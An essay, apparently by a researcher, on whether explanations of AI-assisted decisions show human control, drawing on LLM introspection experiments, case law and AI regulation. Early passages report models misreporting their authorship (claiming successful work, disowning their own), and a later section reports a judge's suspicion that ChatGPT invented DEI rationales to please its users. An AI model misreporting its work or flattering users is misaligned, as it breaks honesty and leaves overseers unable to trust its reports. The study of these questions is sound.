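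In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with longer inserted passages. They used trivial questions, such as whether the model preferred indie or blockbuster games, and kept only those a model answered consistently across seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other answer, as though the model had written it. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these passages as not its own, depending on where they appeared, and never disowned a passage it had written. Prompts that gave it more help raised the identification rate considerably.

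Models also often returned to their usual answer without identifying the inserted text as foreign, and sometimes identified it but followed it anyway. Across models, the ability to identify inserted text was almost unrelated to the ability to return to the usual answer. Models were more likely to identify a passage as foreign when its style was unfamiliar, and more likely to return to their usual answer when the passage contradicted their preference. A model's report about written reasoning is therefore an uncertain guide to how much that reasoning affects its answer.

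Wang and colleagues found a more human-looking error when they asked models about records of programming work. Some models, including GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 made the opposite mistake and disowned most of its own successful work. Stray formatting marks also affected the answers. These models seem to have judged authorship partly from how the work looked and how well it turned out, which an outside reader could also judge.

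### A double standard?

In a paper that Peters quotes, John Zerilli and several co-authors argue that it may be unfair to demand faithful explanations from machines, because people are often mistaken about their own motives. They add that people's talent for inventing justifications hides these mistakes. The philosopher Cameron Buckner cites the experiments with swapped photographs in support of a similar view.

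Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, puts human beings in the same category as the most complex learning systems. In principle one could trace every operation in a brain or a deep network, but this wouldn't help anyone understand how it reached a decision. Instead, we explain people's decisions by their beliefs and desires. We might say, for example, that a judge gave a light sentence because she believed the offender was remorseful. Zerilli borrows Daniel Dennett's example of a chess computer, whose moves we can predict fairly well by supposing that it wants to win and knows the rules. He argues that explanations of this kind are often enough to judge whether an automated decision is justified, provided they track how the system behaves.

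If the explanation "the system stops payments when it believes earnings are under-declared" matched the system's behaviour across many different files, the claimant could learn a good deal from it about how the system responds to payslips. But somebody would first have to run those files through the system to find out whether the explanation held. The evidence about control would come from that testing, which the explanation would conveniently summarise.

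Peters accepts that people confabulate but denies that this makes them as opaque as machines. A person who gives a reason tends to act in line with it afterwards, as regulative accounts of self-explanation hold. A recruiter who rejects an applicant for lack of experience and then hires someone with less can expect criticism. By contrast, a program like LIME has no effect on the system it explains. If LIME wrongly identifies age as the factor when the system uses ethnicity, the system will go on using ethnicity until a programmer notices. Peters adds that making the system follow the simple explanation would defeat the purpose of using a complex system.

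Peters's evidence about people is weaker than his account of the machines. He infers that people usually live up to their stated reasons because others seldom accuse them of inconsistency. But the claimant has seen only one of the officer's decisions, so he could hardly accuse her of inconsistency. Peters also says he knows of no study comparing how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions, and he claims only that the human ones are sometimes better.

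A language model that explains itself fits his description of the machines less neatly, because the same network produces both the choice and the explanation. Training it to explain itself better changes the network that will make the next choice. But Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report weights they had already learned to use, so the reports moved closer to the choices. This did not create anything like a commitment, which would require the model's choices to move closer to its reports. One could test for this by training a model to report that Macbeth cares about ceiling height when its choices show that he doesn't, and then checking whether it starts picking condos with high ceilings.

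Within a single conversation, a model's earlier words can influence its later ones because it reads them before continuing. When Wang and colleagues inserted reasoning for the answer that Claude Opus 4.5 didn't usually give, about half the time it failed to return to its usual answer. The model didn't write that reasoning, though, and the influence ends with the conversation unless somebody saves the text or trains the model on it. A developer who did this systematically could produce a model that keeps to its stated reasons. The officer might need similar help from a supervisor who remembers what she wrote. Peters is right about programs that explain a system from outside, but his contrast needn't hold for every machine.

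It also isn't a double standard to give the officer and the system the same altered file. The system is easier to test. If the office has kept the version it used on the Monday, it can run that version on the altered file as many times as it likes, and the complaint won't have changed how that version works. The officer can't be retested in this way, because the complaint may have made them more careful.

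### What a faithful explanation leaves open

Suppose the office gets a completely faithful explanation of the recommendation: the gap and the unanswered letters raised the score, and nothing else affected it. The claimant was in hospital when the letters arrived, which the explanation correctly leaves out. The explanation would be the same whether the system had no way to use a hospital note or could have used one but nobody entered it. To find out which is true, someone has to add the note and run the file again.

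The explanation also doesn't show that anyone controlled the result. Somebody set the threshold at 55, perhaps after studying hundreds of wrongly stopped payments, or perhaps because it was the software's default. The officer may have checked the recommendation or accepted it without checking. A faithful account of how the system reached its score would be the same in all these cases.

Lindsey's experiments also separate reporting from control. To test whether models could adjust their own internal states, he measured those states rather than relying on the models' reports. He told the models either to think about aquariums or not to think about them while copying out an unrelated sentence. Activity associated with aquariums was stronger when he had told them to think about aquariums, so they had some ability to adjust it, at least on instruction. In the experiments with added concepts, Claude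 Opus 4.1 reported an unexpected pattern related to loudness or shouting. The report was accurate and depended on the state it described, but Lindsey had caused that state by adding the pattern.

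## When courts accept reasons supplied after a decision

If the claimant took the benefits office to court, the judge would have to decide how much weight to give the officer's letter. Public bodies often come to a hearing with better reasons than they had when they acted, and American and English judges have developed rules for this. In two later cases, one Australian and one American, judges faced the more basic question of whether the official responsible for a letter had decided the matter at all.

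### The grounds an agency gave when it acted

The American rule takes its name from *SEC v. Chenery*. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, had refused to let a company's managers benefit fully from shares they bought during its reorganisation, citing earlier court decisions about managers' duties. In 1943 the Supreme Court held that those decisions didn't support the refusal. The Commission's lawyers argued that its experience of such reorganisations justified the refusal anyway, but the Court would not uphold the order on a ground the Commission hadn't relied on when it acted. The Commission then reconsidered the case and reached the same result, this time relying on its experience, and the Court upheld its order in 1947.

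The Court extended the rule to new situations over the following decades. In *Burlington Truck Lines* (1962), a transport regulator had responded to a boycott by licensing a new trucking company. It had not explained why it preferred this to a milder remedy, and its lawyers gave reasons only in court. The Court rejected these "post hoc rationalizations". In *Calcutt v. FDIC* (2023), a banking regulator had banned a man from the industry. An appeal court found legal mistakes in the regulator's reasoning but upheld the ban because it thought the evidence was sufficient. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the regulator because judges, like the regulator's lawyers, may not save a decision by supplying a better reason for it.

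Judge Andrew Oldham (2026), in *Doe v. United States Department of Health and Human Services*, applied these cases to the claim of a doctor who wanted an adverse report removed from a national database. The doctor had found new documents and asked the department to reconsider. It replied that he was not eligible for further review, although its own guidance indicated that he was. In court, the department argued that it had examined the new documents and rejected his request on the merits. Oldham held that the court could not accept this account, because the department had told the doctor something else at the time. Under the Chenery rule, the department would have lost even if the account were true, and Oldham did not find that it was false.

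Suppose the benefits office had recorded only the two unanswered letters as its reason when it stopped the payment, and the officer added the earnings gap a week later. A court applying this rule would judge the decision on the letters alone. If they didn't justify it, the office would have to decide again, and might stop the payment again because of the earnings gap.

### Explaining a record and contradicting it

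English courts are more flexible. In the leading case, *Ermakov* (1995), a council had refused to house a homeless applicant, and its officer later told the court that his reasons differed from those in the decision letter. The Court of Appeal's test, quoted in UK Human Rights Blog's *When a decision-maker gives retro-reasons* (2013), allows judges to admit later evidence to explain the stated reasons and, exceptionally, to correct or add to them. The function of such evidence should generally be "elucidation not fundamental alteration, confirmation not contradiction". Judges may not uphold a decision on evidence that the real reasons were wholly different from the stated ones.

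The blog applies this to a 2013 case about a plan for 25 affordable homes in the Cornish village of Lanner. Local policy allowed about 12, but Cornwall Council stated in its written reasons that the plan complied. When the parish council sued, Cornwall produced evidence that everyone on its planning committee had known that the plan broke the policy. The Court of Appeal held that the trial judge should have refused this evidence because it contradicted the council's own records. The blog explains that judges in such cases seldom hear witnesses in person, so the authority's version of the facts usually prevails, and in return the authority must stand by its records. The parish still didn't get the permission cancelled, partly because Cornwall had by then made the decision again, with correct reasons.

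Lord Justice Singh (2022), in *David Sahota, R (on the application of) v Herefordshire Council*, held that the trial judge could admit an official's later explanation of his advice. A farmer wanted to build a cattle shed, and David Sahota feared that manure would run off into the River Wye. In August 2019 the council's ecology officer, James Bisset, advised that the shed was too small to need a detailed assessment of air emissions and that he had identified no likely significant effects on protected sites. The planning committee granted permission the following June. When Sahota sued, Bisset explained his advice in a witness statement. Singh considered the statement admissible because Bisset was setting out his "workings" for a conclusion already in the report to the committee. He distinguished this from relying on information that arose after the decision, which could lead to a "rolling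 review" in which nothing is ever settled. Singh added that the statement might help Sahota, whose lawyer could now attack reasoning that the report hadn't revealed.

Bisset wrote the statement fourteen months after giving his advice. Singh accepted that it described what Bisset had been thinking at the time, and nothing in the judgment suggests otherwise. But someone who had forgotten his workings and sincerely reconstructed them from the file would have written a statement that fitted the record just as well. The benefits officer's letter would also pass this test easily. Checking explanations against the record is a good way to catch officials who contradict it, but it can't detect a confabulated explanation that agrees with it. It can also lead a court to exclude a true explanation, because Cornwall's councillors may really have known that they were breaking the policy.

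Sahota's lawyer also objected that the committee, not Bisset, had made the decision, so his workings were irrelevant. Singh replied that when councillors follow an officer's recommendation, courts infer that they did so for the officer's reasons, unless something suggests otherwise. That inference was reasonable in Herefordshire, where a transcript showed councillors questioning the planning officers about ecology. A judge who made the same inference about the benefits officer would be much too generous, crediting her with the reasons on her screen even if she had approved sixty recommendations without reading any of them.

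### What the two rules protect

The Chenery rule mainly protects Congress's choice of who decides. In 1947 the Supreme Court tied the rule to determinations that "an administrative agency alone is authorized to make". If a lawyer or judge supplies the reason, the decision rests on the judgement of someone Congress never authorized to make it. The rule also encourages officials to deliberate before they decide, because reasons they think of later can't save the decision. Philip Tetlock's experiment with the murder case suggests that advance notice can have this effect.

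*Ermakov* is more about evidence of the official's real grounds. A record made before anyone complained is usually better evidence of those grounds than a statement written to win a case, so a court can more safely admit the later statement when it agrees with the record. Singh notes that judges may be stricter where a statute requires the official to give reasons, as it does with planning inspectors. In those cases the court is also protecting the duty to explain.

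An office can satisfy both rules even when its officer had no control over the decision. Suppose the system at the benefits office writes "earnings gap, two unanswered letters" into the file whenever an officer clicks "approve". The office then has a contemporaneous record of its grounds and never needs to change its explanation. Unless some other law requires a person to review the case, neither rule gives the office a reason to check whether the officer read the file.

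*Chenery Unmasked*, a law article, argues that the Supreme Court was wrong to make the American rule categorical, because relying on reasons given later is sometimes sensible. In the article's account, courts have responded by quietly evading the rule, which has left the law confused. Judges created the rule to encourage responsible agencies and save the courts' time, and the Constitution doesn't require it, so judges could replace it with a case-by-case approach. The original dispute shows the drawback of a strict rule, since the Commission took years to reach the same result with better reasons.

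But a flexible approach requires judges to distinguish a late account of real deliberation from a reconstruction, and the experiments with swapped photographs showed that this is hard to do from the words alone. Flexibility is therefore safer when other evidence, such as notes or a clerk's memory of a phone call, supports the official's later account. Without such evidence, it seems better to make the office decide again, at least when a second decision would be quick.

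### A letter the officer had not read

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including roughly $335,000 in interest. In November 2014 his accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. An officer, Mr Celantano, discussed payment with Pintarich and then keyed some details into a template for bulk letters. The resulting letter said the office agreed to accept $839,115.43, including interest, by 30 January. Celantano didn't read it before it went out. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later told him it had sent the letter by mistake, and in 2016 it cancelled only a small part of the interest.

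In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the question was whether the tax office had already cancelled most of the interest in 2014. If it had, it could not decide the matter again. Two of the three judges, Moshinsky and Derrington, agreed that anyone would naturally read the letter as Pintarich had, but they ruled against him. They held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had concluded that Pintarich could have time to pay, but had not reached a conclusion about the interest. He believed, wrongly, that he had no authority to cancel so much.

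The ruling depended on what Celantano had been thinking, and by the trial he had no independent memory of his conversation with Pintarich. But he had made a note at the time, recording that Pintarich should pay the tax "whilst we consider the remission" of the interest. The note is much better evidence than his later testimony that he hadn't decided. Even so, the result contrasts oddly with *Ermakov*. An English council can't normally defend a decision by showing that its officer had something else in mind when he wrote the letter, but the Australian office avoided being bound by its letter in just this way. The cases differ because the Australian judges were asking whether a decision had been made at all, while the English judges were asking what the reasons for one were.

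The third judge, Kerr, accepted that officials usually reach a conclusion before they announce it, but he refused to make this a requirement. He would have asked whether the officer's act was within the office's normal practice, and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. Celantano had the authority to cancel the interest, the office had given him the request, and he meant to send a letter in response to it. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake in it, and signs it without checking. He argued that if officials could disown such letters by pointing to what they had really been thinking, nobody could rely on them as Pintarich's bank had relied on this one.

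The majority admitted that the result might seem unfair but thought such cases would be rare. Kerr doubted this, because Australian departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk, often with no human involved until someone asked for a review. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, agrees with him on this point. She cites a 2017 count of 29 legal provisions that let computers make decisions for Australian federal agencies. She also regrets that the High Court, Australia's highest, refused to hear a further appeal.

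Kerr is more persuasive than the majority about incentives. On the majority's view, an office whose staff send letters without reading them can disown those letters more easily than a careful office can. But the majority has a point about the statute, which allowed the office to cancel interest only if it was satisfied that certain conditions held. Nobody there had considered whether they did. Kerr answers that a defective decision is still a decision. The tax office could have argued that the letter was an invalid decision, but chose not to.

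The benefits claimant might be able to use the majority's test to argue that the officer made no decision to stop his payment, because she never opened his file. But she did mean to stop every payment in her queue, whereas Celantano never meant to cancel the interest. The majority didn't say how much thought it takes to reach a conclusion.

### Grants that ended on a chatbot's reasons

In early April 2025, more than 1,400 people and organisations learned that they had lost grants worth over $100 million in total from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US agency that funds research and education. On 7 May 2026, the federal judge Colleen McMahon (2026) ruled the terminations unlawful in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. She had the officials' emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony, so her opinion describes in unusual detail how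 the officials arrived at their reasons.

The new administration wanted to end grants connected with "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), among other subjects. NEH staff had rated each grant for such connections. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh then took over the review. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the President had created to cut spending, and had no experience in government or in awarding grants. For grants that NEH staff had marked "not applicable", Fox pasted a short description of each project into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and to explain its answer in under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI and didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither man read the grant applications.

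One project was a history of how the plastics industry influenced cities' building codes. ChatGPT answered yes, described the project in a sentence that had nothing to do with diversity, and added "#DEI". It also linked a plan to digitise old books with movable flaps to DEI, saying the plan promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". Fox copied such answers into the final lists under the heading "DEI Rationale". SDNY Blog, which covers the court's rulings, quotes McMahon's finding that there was no "meaningful review of whether that rationale made sense".

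McMahon suspects that ChatGPT inferred what the men wanted and supplied reasons to please them. She had not tested this, and Fox's prompt allowed ChatGPT to answer no. A simpler explanation is that almost anything can "relate at all" to an undefined term.

Courts usually suspect justifications because they come late. The justifications for ending these grants existed before the termination letters went out, so a court that checked only the dates would have found nothing wrong with them. But Fox testified that he was looking for more grants to put "on the road to termination", and he used ChatGPT to highlight why a grant might relate to DEI.

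The letters gave other reasons. They told grantees that their projects no longer served the agency's priorities and failed to comply with the terms of the grant, though DOGE had not examined whether any of them complied. A court can hold an agency to its real grounds only if someone can find out what they were, and neither the letters nor the 27 documents that the government first produced as its record of the decision revealed the use of ChatGPT. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that this record was incomplete because it contained no contemporaneous explanation of how anyone had chosen the grants. The government then handed over about 3,700 more documents, including the material on ChatGPT.

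### Who had decided

The letters carried the name of Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, who later testified that he "was the final decider". McMahon rejected this. DOGE staff had drafted the letters, typed in McDonald's signature and sent them. McDonald didn't know that they had used ChatGPT, and he couldn't explain why some grants had survived when similar ones hadn't. McMahon found this last point telling, but it is weak evidence by itself, since people can forget their reasons or have trouble stating them.

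An email from 1 April is much stronger evidence. McDonald asked Fox to spare the projects whose rationale made clear they had no DEI component, but conceded, "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation. The outcome therefore stayed the same when McDonald's assessment went against it, which is the sign of a nominal reviewer under the altered-file test.

McMahon concluded that DOGE had "decisive control" over which grants would end, meaning that it had the last word. It is less clear that Fox and Cavanaugh controlled each termination in the sense of basing it on their own assessment of the project. They could save a grant if they wanted to, and they kept about 40, mostly archives such as the papers of George Washington. They also had their own view of which grants were bad, and had sorted some into lists before meeting the NEH's leaders. But when they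 relied on ChatGPT's answer without checking it, they had no assessment of their own. Nothing in the plastics project's application could have changed their minds, because they never looked at it.

The government argued that ChatGPT had been only an "intermediary step", and that any discrimination between viewpoints was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon compared this argument to a comedian's character who blamed the devil for her behaviour. Because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, she saw no distinction between the government and ChatGPT. Sidley's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a law firm's commentary, draws from this the general principle that a decision-maker can't choose a tool for a task and then escape responsibility by blaming it.

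### Responsibility without considered judgement

McMahon ruled the terminations unlawful on three grounds, none of which was the lack of review. The government had violated the First Amendment by penalising viewpoints it disliked, and had also violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. DOGE had also acted without any legal authority, since Congress had given power over the grants to the NEH's chair. Fox and Cavanaugh would still have lost if they had read every application with care and ended the same grants because of the views in them.

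Tech Policy Press' *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI* argues that Fox's exchange with ChatGPT mattered as evidence of motive. Officials rarely write down that they are selecting people for a forbidden reason, but Fox had to tell the chatbot what to look for. A saved prompt can therefore be a good record of what an official was trying to do at the time, though it can't show whether he thought about the answer.

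The plaintiffs had also complained that the government ended the grants without considering them individually, which they called "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs how federal agencies act. McMahon's three grounds do not include a ruling on whether agencies may use reasons written by a machine. The Chenery rule wouldn't exclude such reasons if the agency adopted them when it acted. But in her earlier ruling on the record, McMahon cited two further Supreme Court requirements. An agency must examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation, and its justification must be genuine. An official who copies a chatbot's sentence about an application that nobody has read would struggle to meet the first requirement. Whether he met the second would depend on his real reason for ending the grant. An official who used a chatbot to draft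 reasons he had already weighed could meet both.

McMahon's ruling came from a trial court, so other courts need not follow it. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*, she ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters but did not order it to pay the grants immediately. ACLS (2026), the association of scholarly societies that brought one of the two lawsuits, also has an appeal about the closure of NEH offices and programmes, but that appeal doesn't concern the grants or ChatGPT.

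McMahon held the government responsible for classifications that nobody in it had properly considered. In *Pintarich*, Kerr would similarly have bound the Australian tax office to a sentence that its officer had never read. Both judges looked at who had the authority, who had chosen the tool and who had sent the letter, so neither had to pretend that the official had weighed the matter. The majority in *Pintarich* made responsibility depend on a mental process, and Pintarich, who had done everything the letter asked, bore the consequences of the officer's inattention.

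In law as well, an agent can therefore be responsible for a decision without having controlled it. A court could hold the benefits office responsible for stopping the claimant's payment without finding that the officer had considered his case, so the ruling would not be evidence that she had considered it.

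## What shows control when an AI-assisted decision is carried out before it is explained

The claimant lost his money on Monday night and got his explanation a week later. Lawmakers have responded to this kind of delay by giving people a right to an explanation once a decision has affected them, and by requiring organisations to put someone in a position to control the decision before it takes effect. An office could do the first without the second if it explained every stopped payment accurately but employed nobody who would have refused to stop one.

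### A right to an explanation afterwards

If the benefits office were in the European Union, the claimant could turn to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whose Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The agency that made the assessment would not explain it fully, partly because it regarded its method as a trade secret.

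The Court held that the agency had to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data, in terms the customer could understand. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that the agency might meet this requirement by saying how far different data would have changed the result. An agency that thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

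This is close to what the claimant needs. An office that followed the Court's suggestion would tell him whether payslips would have changed the recommendation. He couldn't learn that from a SHAP explanation or the officer's letter. But he would learn only about the system, not whether the officer had opened his file.

The claimant also can't easily tell whether he has this right. Article 15(1)(h) guarantees the information for decisions under Article 22, which covers those based "solely" on automated processing. So he can insist on it if the officer clicked through her queue without reading his file, but perhaps not if she read it, and he doesn't know which she did.

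Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, avoids this difficulty. It covers decisions that organisations make on the basis of a high-risk system's output, even if a person took part. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask what its main elements were and what role the system played. The officer's letter left out the software's recommendation, so it would not satisfy Article 86. The officer could easily add that the software made a recommendation, but would find it harder to say how much the recommendation mattered, since people in the experiments on AI advice often misjudged this.

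### Requiring a person beforehand

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that significantly affects them, with exceptions that include decisions authorised by national law with suitable safeguards. An office can't avoid Article 22 just by having someone click "approve". European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

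In the *SCHUFA* case, which the Court of Justice decided in December 2023, a German bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. On this reasoning, the benefits system's recommendation could count as the decision if officers nearly always follow it, whatever the office calls their role.

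Article 14 of the AI Act mainly governs how high-risk systems are designed. Developers must build them so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to the risk of relying on them too much, and disregard or reverse their output. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A "refuse" button and a training course would help the benefits office comply, even if its officers never refused anything.

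California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, regulates how employers discipline and dismiss staff. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* explains that an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system for these decisions. An employer that "primarily relies" on one must have a person corroborate the result, and can't use it if that person cannot corroborate it or finds it misleading. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that flags an employee for chronic absence. If the reviewer sees in her file that the absences were protected leave, the employer can't use the flag to dismiss her.

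The reviewer in this example found a fact that the software had missed. But a reviewer asked to corroborate a result may look mainly for support, like an officer who opens a file only to check that the earnings gap is there. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill required an "independent investigation" whenever an employer used a system's output to help make such a decision. The enacted law requires less and doesn't define "primarily relies". Sensibly, though, once someone shows that the employer used a system, the law makes the employer prove that it either did not primarily rely on the system or met the requirements for human review and notice.

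Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act instead covers important decisions about jobs, loans, housing and other matters if an automated system "materially influences" them. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) notes that the act has no general exception for companies whose staff review every output.

The rules that Colorado's Department of Law adopted in November 2026 add a presumption that a score mattered if the company reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process", as quoted in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026). The company can rebut this with evidence that the person deciding independently analysed substantial other information and had enough time, authority and expertise to do so. In an example from the rules, a hiring manager interviews every candidate, reads their work samples and looks at their AI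 scores. The employer can probably rebut the presumption if it has evidence of that review, but it can't if the manager simply hired the person at the top of the list.

The presumption puts the burden on the party that can keep records. But it only settles whether the law applies, and an employer that rebuts it owes the applicant none of the disclosures below. Otherwise, the employer must tell a rejected applicant within 30 days what part the system played. If the applicant asks, a person must review the decision within 45 days, without help from AI. According to Duane Morris' *Colorado’s Proposed Rules Require Meaningful Human Review And Reconsideration Of Employment Decisions* (2026), that person must have authority to override the decision, but the employer has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". So Colorado encourages independent judgement before the decision,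 but the human review it requires comes after the rejection.

The benefits claimant would get neither. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the department does not think the Act applies to state and local governments.

The table shows when each rule takes effect.

| Rule | What it provides | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | Information about an automated decision, on request | 25 May 2018 |
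| GDPR Article 22 | Limits on solely automated decisions | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act Article 86 | Explanation of the decision and the system's role, on request | 2 August 2026 in the original Act |
| AI Act Article 14 | A design that allows human oversight | 2 December 2027 for benefits systems |
| California SB 947 | Human corroboration of some dismissals and discipline, then a notice | 1 July 2027 |
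| Colorado's Act and rules | Disclosure and human review after an adverse decision | 1 January 2027, with enforcement on hold |

The EU postponed Article 14 in 2026 along with other duties for high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it is unclear how much a claimant can use it before the postponed duties begin. The AI company xAI has challenged the Colorado Act. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that the state can't enforce the Act until 14 days after a court rules on xAI's motion, and that the rules still needed a formal opinion and publication in late November.

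### Tracking and tracing

These laws mostly leave open what a person must do to control a decision that a machine helps to make. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an answer in 2018, while trying to define "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. Writers in that debate had pointed out that a soldier who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on is involved in every shot without controlling any of them.

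Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for control, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. By "system" they mean the machine together with the people and institutions around it. They adapted the tracking condition from Fischer and Ravizza's work on reasons-responsiveness. Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her answerable for its effects.

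The tracking condition applies to the benefits office as a whole. If the software would have withdrawn its recommendation on receiving payslips, the office responded to that reason even on the Monday when the officer was careless. If the software can't read hospital notes and the officer doesn't look for them, the office fails to respond to a reason that ought to count. One could check this by sending an altered file through the whole office and seeing whether the payment stops.

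But the result depends on which reasons are relevant. An office that wants to cut spending could build a system that responds precisely to that aim. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would object that the office had left out moral reasons it should have included. This is a good objection, but somebody has to decide what those reasons are before anyone can test whether the office responds to them.

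The tracing condition is hard to meet in an office that divides up the work. The manager who bought the software may know how often it makes mistakes but never hears of the claimant, while the officer who has the claimant's file may know nothing about the mistakes. Putting someone's name on the letter doesn't help, as the ruling on the humanities grants showed. Both conditions also have to hold when the payment stops, so a letter written a week later can be at most evidence that they did.

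### Whether the reviewer needs an explanation

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a reviewer often can't be responsible for following or rejecting a recommendation without an explanation of it. They imagine Herbert, a hiring manager. If he rejects April because she is a Black woman, we can blame him. If an automated system ranks her last for the same reason, and nobody could have foreseen this, there may be nobody to blame. They want to close this "responsibility gap". They think closing it would be more just to people like April, and that someone who expects blame will take more care.

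Baum and colleagues propose that a person should often make the final decision. But this won't close the responsibility gap if Herbert follows the recommendation without knowing what it is based on. He then knows that he is rejecting April's application but not that he is discriminating against her. People are normally responsible only for what they know, or should know, they are doing, so Baum and colleagues conclude that Herbert needs an explanation. They prefer one that gives reasons for the recommendation, especially when he disagrees with it.

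Disagreement makes the argument stronger. Suppose a system recommends the best option given the information it has, and the reviewer knows a further fact. The recommendation would look terrible to anyone who had both sets of information, but the reviewer can't see what the system relied on, so he can't combine them. Baum and colleagues think it would be wrong to blame him. The benefits officer could be in this position if she knows that one employer reports earnings late but her screen shows only the word "stop".

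Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't think human control always depends on explanations like this, and the officer's case partly supports them. She has the file, so she can compare the figures and reach her own view without knowing how the software produced its recommendation. She needs an explanation mainly when her view and the recommendation differ and she has to work out whether the recommendation reflects something she missed.

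If the explanation arrives only after the decision is carried out, Herbert can't have used it to make that decision. By Baum and colleagues' argument, he was therefore not responsible for discriminating against April when he rejected her, and nothing he learns later changes what he knew at the time. He might still be to blame for acting without asking for an explanation he could have had. Once he knows why the system ranked April last, he also becomes responsible for what he does next, since leaving the rejection in place is a new decision that he makes knowingly. Similarly, the officer who discovers a week later that the system ignored a hospital note has to decide whether to restore the payment.

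An explanation that arrives in time doesn't guarantee control either, because the officer can ignore it.

### Reviewers with a target

In one case from health insurance, reviewers could disagree with a system but had reason not to. A program called nH Predict compares an older patient with about six million earlier patients to estimate how long she will need nursing home care after leaving hospital. naviHealth, a company the insurer UnitedHealth acquired in 2020, used the program to manage care for people on Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US health insurance scheme for older people.

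In March 2023 the health news site STAT reported on Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. A program estimated that she would need 16.6 days of care, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. Her medical notes showed that she was in severe pain and couldn't dress or use the toilet without help. More than a year later, a judge found the insurer's conclusion "at best, speculative" and ruled that the insurer owed her for the rest of her care.

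That November, STAT reported that naviHealth's managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the program's estimate, down from 3%. For a stay like Walter's, 1% is about four hours. A reviewer who thought a patient needed another week could say so, but she would miss her target if she acted on that view often. If her managers measured the average across her patients, she could offset a longer stay by shortening someone else's. Each patient's care would then depend partly on who else was on her list.

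Patients' families sued UnitedHealth the same month in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. They allege that staff risked discipline if they departed from the estimates, and that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time, although only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. UnitedHealth denies using the program to decide coverage. It says the program is a guide and that medical directors make the decisions using Medicare's criteria.

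In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law displaced them, but he allowed the breach of contract claims to continue. UnitedHealth had told patients in its plan documents that clinical staff and doctors would make these decisions, so the court can ask whether they did. The ruling did not settle whether the allegations are true. The 90% figure doesn't show that most refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

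If the allegations are true, asking the doctors for their reasons would not have revealed the problem. A doctor could truthfully cite a patient's progress in walking as a reason to end her care, even if the date came from the program. To find out how much control the doctor had, an investigator would need to see the targets and what happened to people who missed them.

### Evidence of control, and how it misleads

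The officer's manager, a regulator or a court could look for six kinds of evidence, most of which also appear in Colorado's rules on rebutting the presumption.

| Evidence | What would support control | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to refuse | The officer can refuse a stop without permission or penalty | She may never use her authority, or a target may discourage her from using it |
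| Time spent | She had the file open long enough to read it | She may have left it open over lunch, or been expert enough to decide a simple case in seconds |
| Information seen | She opened documents that could have counted against the stop | She may not have read them, or the system may have chosen what she saw |
| Contemporaneous record | She recorded her grounds before the payment stopped | Software may have filled in the record, or she may have copied the recommendation |
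| Override rate | She refuses some recommendations, mostly wrong ones | Good advice gives her little to refuse, and random refusals can look like judgement |
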